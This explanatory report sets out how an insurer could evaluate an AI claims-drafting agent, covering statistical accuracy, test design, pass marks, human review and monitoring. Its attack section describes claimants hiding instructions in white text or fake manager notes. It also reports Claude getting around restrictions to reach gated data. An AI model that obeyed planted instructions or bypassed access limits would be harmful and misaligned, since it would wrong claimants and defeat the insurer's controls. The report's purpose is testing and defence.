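NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the testers might have chosen. An insurer needs the generalised figure because next month's claims won't be in the test. That figure is less certain, since a different selection of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised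 accuracy.

Running the same questions again reduces only part of the uncertainty. If a tester runs each of n cases k times, the variance of the estimated generalised accuracy is roughly

(B + W/k) / n

where B is the variation between cases and W is the variation between repeated runs of the same case. More runs reduce W/k but do nothing about B. Suppose an insurer runs 30 letters ten times each, and B and W are equal. Its 300 runs then provide about as much information as 55 different letters run once. If all 300 were clean, the upper bound on the error rate would be roughly 5%, not 1%.

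NIST estimates the two kinds of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, which is related to the item response model behind CAISI's overall scores. In one example, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging logical arguments. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to get the same logic question right on one run and wrong on the next.

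The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If an agent gives different decisions on the same claim, the supplier can run the agent three times on each claim and send disagreements to a person. If it always misreads a certain repair company's invoices, running it three times will only repeat the mistake, so the insurer should send those invoices straight to a person. In Humanity's First Exam, consistent and inconsistent failures each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

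### An insurer buys a claims agent

Suppose a home insurer receives 50,000 claims a month. It is considering an agent that reads the claim form, letters and photographs, looks up the policy, and drafts a decision to pay, refuse or ask for more information. A claims handler would approve each decision. A software supplier built the agent on a frontier model and chose its prompt, tools and filters.

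| The insurer's question | Government | Vendor | Independent evaluators | Auditors | Left for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the right decision? | Scores on code, science and maths, little on documents | Office-work scores on tests the vendor selected | The same tests run on several models, including tests with images | Nothing | Accuracy on the insurer's own claims |
| How often does it fail, and do handlers notice? | Statistical methods, but no failure rate for claims | Error rates on the vendor's own tasks | Consistency over repeated tries | Whether the supplier records and reviews errors | The rate of serious errors and the share that handlers catch |
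| Can a claimant manipulate it? | Hijacking tests of a few open-weight models | Tests of resistance to hidden instructions | Success rates over repeated attacks | Attack tests, if the agent itself is certified | Attacks on the complete product |
| Does it stay within its permissions? | Behaviour in simulated hacking tasks | Office-task tests and incident reports | Tests for deception and rule-breaking | Who can change its permissions | What it does when something blocks its work |
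| Are claimants' data safe? | Little, unless the service has a FedRAMP authorisation | Terms on storage, access and training | Little | The best evidence, if the scope includes this product | The insurer's own settings and logs |
| Will it stay available and unchanged? | Nothing, and a government may itself cut off access | Version names, notice periods and retirement dates | Dated scores for each version | How the supplier approves changes | Retests and a rehearsal with the fallback model |

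The published evidence can save the insurer a lot of work on data protection and helps narrow the choice of model, but it is of very little help in judging whether the decisions are right. The supplier may have its own test results, which deserve the same questions as a vendor's system card, above all whether the tests were run on the version being offered.

### Choosing the claims for the pilot

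NIST's ARIA programme evaluates AI systems in three layers: model testing, attacks by testers, and field testing with people in realistic conditions (GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). The insurer can test the agent in the same order, first by running it on old claims, then by attacking it, and then by letting handlers use it.

An insurer testing an AI agent on old claims should draw them at random from a full year, since a sample from June would contain few claims for burst pipes. It also needs to remove the final decision from each file, or the agent could copy it.

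A random sample will include too few of the rare claims that do the most damage when the agent gets them wrong. If injuries make up 1% of claims, a sample of 773 will contain about eight. Suppose the agent makes serious errors on 10% of injury claims and 1% of the others. Its overall rate would be about 1.1%, which looks fine even though the agent is too unreliable to draft decisions on injuries. The insurer could add 300 more injury claims and report their results separately.

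The insurer also needs a reliable correct answer for each claim. The decision on file may be wrong, so two experienced handlers should decide each claim independently, with a third settling disagreements. At 20 minutes a claim, two handlers would need about 515 hours for 773 claims, or 13 weeks' work for one person. They should recheck every claim, because rechecking only those where the agent's decision differs from the one on file would miss the claims where both decisions are wrong.

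Even specialists make many mistakes when they write a test. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions in which people could reliably answer the original, then discarded 115 of the groups after checking for ambiguity, faulty answers and similar defects. The insurer should expect to discard some of its test claims too, and should do so before seeing the agent's results.

### Attacking the agent

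A claimant controls much of what the agent reads, so testers should hide instructions where a dishonest claimant could, such as in white text on a repair estimate or in a note that appears to come from a manager. They should attack the whole product, because the supplier's document search or filters may have changed how well the model resists these instructions.

The 3/n rule doesn't work here, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. They keep trying and reuse whatever works. Even if they learned nothing between attempts, an attack with a 0.5% chance of success would have about a 39% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Limiting what a hijacked agent can do is safer than relying on a low success rate. A handler may catch a bad letter that the agent drafts, but a payment it sends may be impossible to recover.

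The insurer should also test what happens when something blocks the agent from doing its job. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Testers could make the policy database unavailable, or put a needed document behind a login the agent doesn't have, and see whether it stops and asks. They should use an imitation of any outside website so that a mistake doesn't affect a real hospital or police force.

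### Pass marks and human comparison

The insurer should write down its pass marks, including what counts as a serious error, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a team that likes the product may decide afterwards that a wrong refusal was only "borderline".

The number of claims tested also affects how often a good product passes. Suppose the agent's true rate of serious errors is 0.25%, well below the insurer's limit of 1%. If the test requires no errors in 299 claims, the agent will fail more than half the time through bad luck. If the test allows up to three errors in 773 claims, the agent will pass about 87% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% will still pass only about 5% of the time. The larger test costs more but is much fairer to the supplier.

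UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough. An insurer could save money with such a stopping rule if it sets it before testing begins.

A sensible pass mark also depends on how well people do the work. People make mistakes even on easy questions. In Humanity's First Exam, individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The insurer should therefore give the same claims to two groups of handlers, one working without the agent and the other reviewing its drafts.

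Suppose handlers working alone make serious errors on 1% of claims, or 500 a month, and the agent makes them on 3% of its drafts, or 1,500. The reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of the agent's errors to match the present standard. It is hard to guess whether they would, because they may check a fluent letter with a plausible reason less closely than a colleague's rough notes. The insurer can measure this by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. It should also record how long the reviews take, since careful checking may use up most of the time the agent saves.

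In the last stage, the agent drafts decisions on live claims while handlers still decide them without seeing the drafts. This protects customers during the trial and shows whether the agent does as well on this month's claims as it did on the old ones.

### Retesting and monitoring

A newer model can be better on average but worse at something the insurer needs. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. The insurer should keep several hundred claims as a fixed test and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model, prompt, tools, filters or effort setting, ideally before the change goes live, if the contract allows it. Nobody should use those claims to improve the prompt, or they will stop being a fair test.

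The most informative claims are those that the old and new versions decide differently. If the update corrects 20 decisions and gets eight wrong that were previously right, it is probably an improvement, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. A claims handler should still read the eight, because if they all involve flood damage, the insurer can keep flood claims away from the new version.

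Some changes don't come from the supplier. A storm may bring thousands of unusual claims in a week, or a repair company may redesign its invoices. In a March 2026 report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use, CAISI argued that testing before deployment is valuable but that there is a growing need to monitor systems in real settings.

Complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring, because few customers complain about being paid too much. The insurer could instead ask experienced handlers to recheck 300 randomly chosen decisions a month. At an error rate of 1%, they would find about three errors. If the insurer investigates whenever they find seven or more, it will get a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the error rate rises to 3%, it has about a four-in-five chance of noticing within a month. By then, as many as 1,500 customers could have received a wrong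 decision. If that is unacceptable, the insurer should check more decisions or check them weekly.
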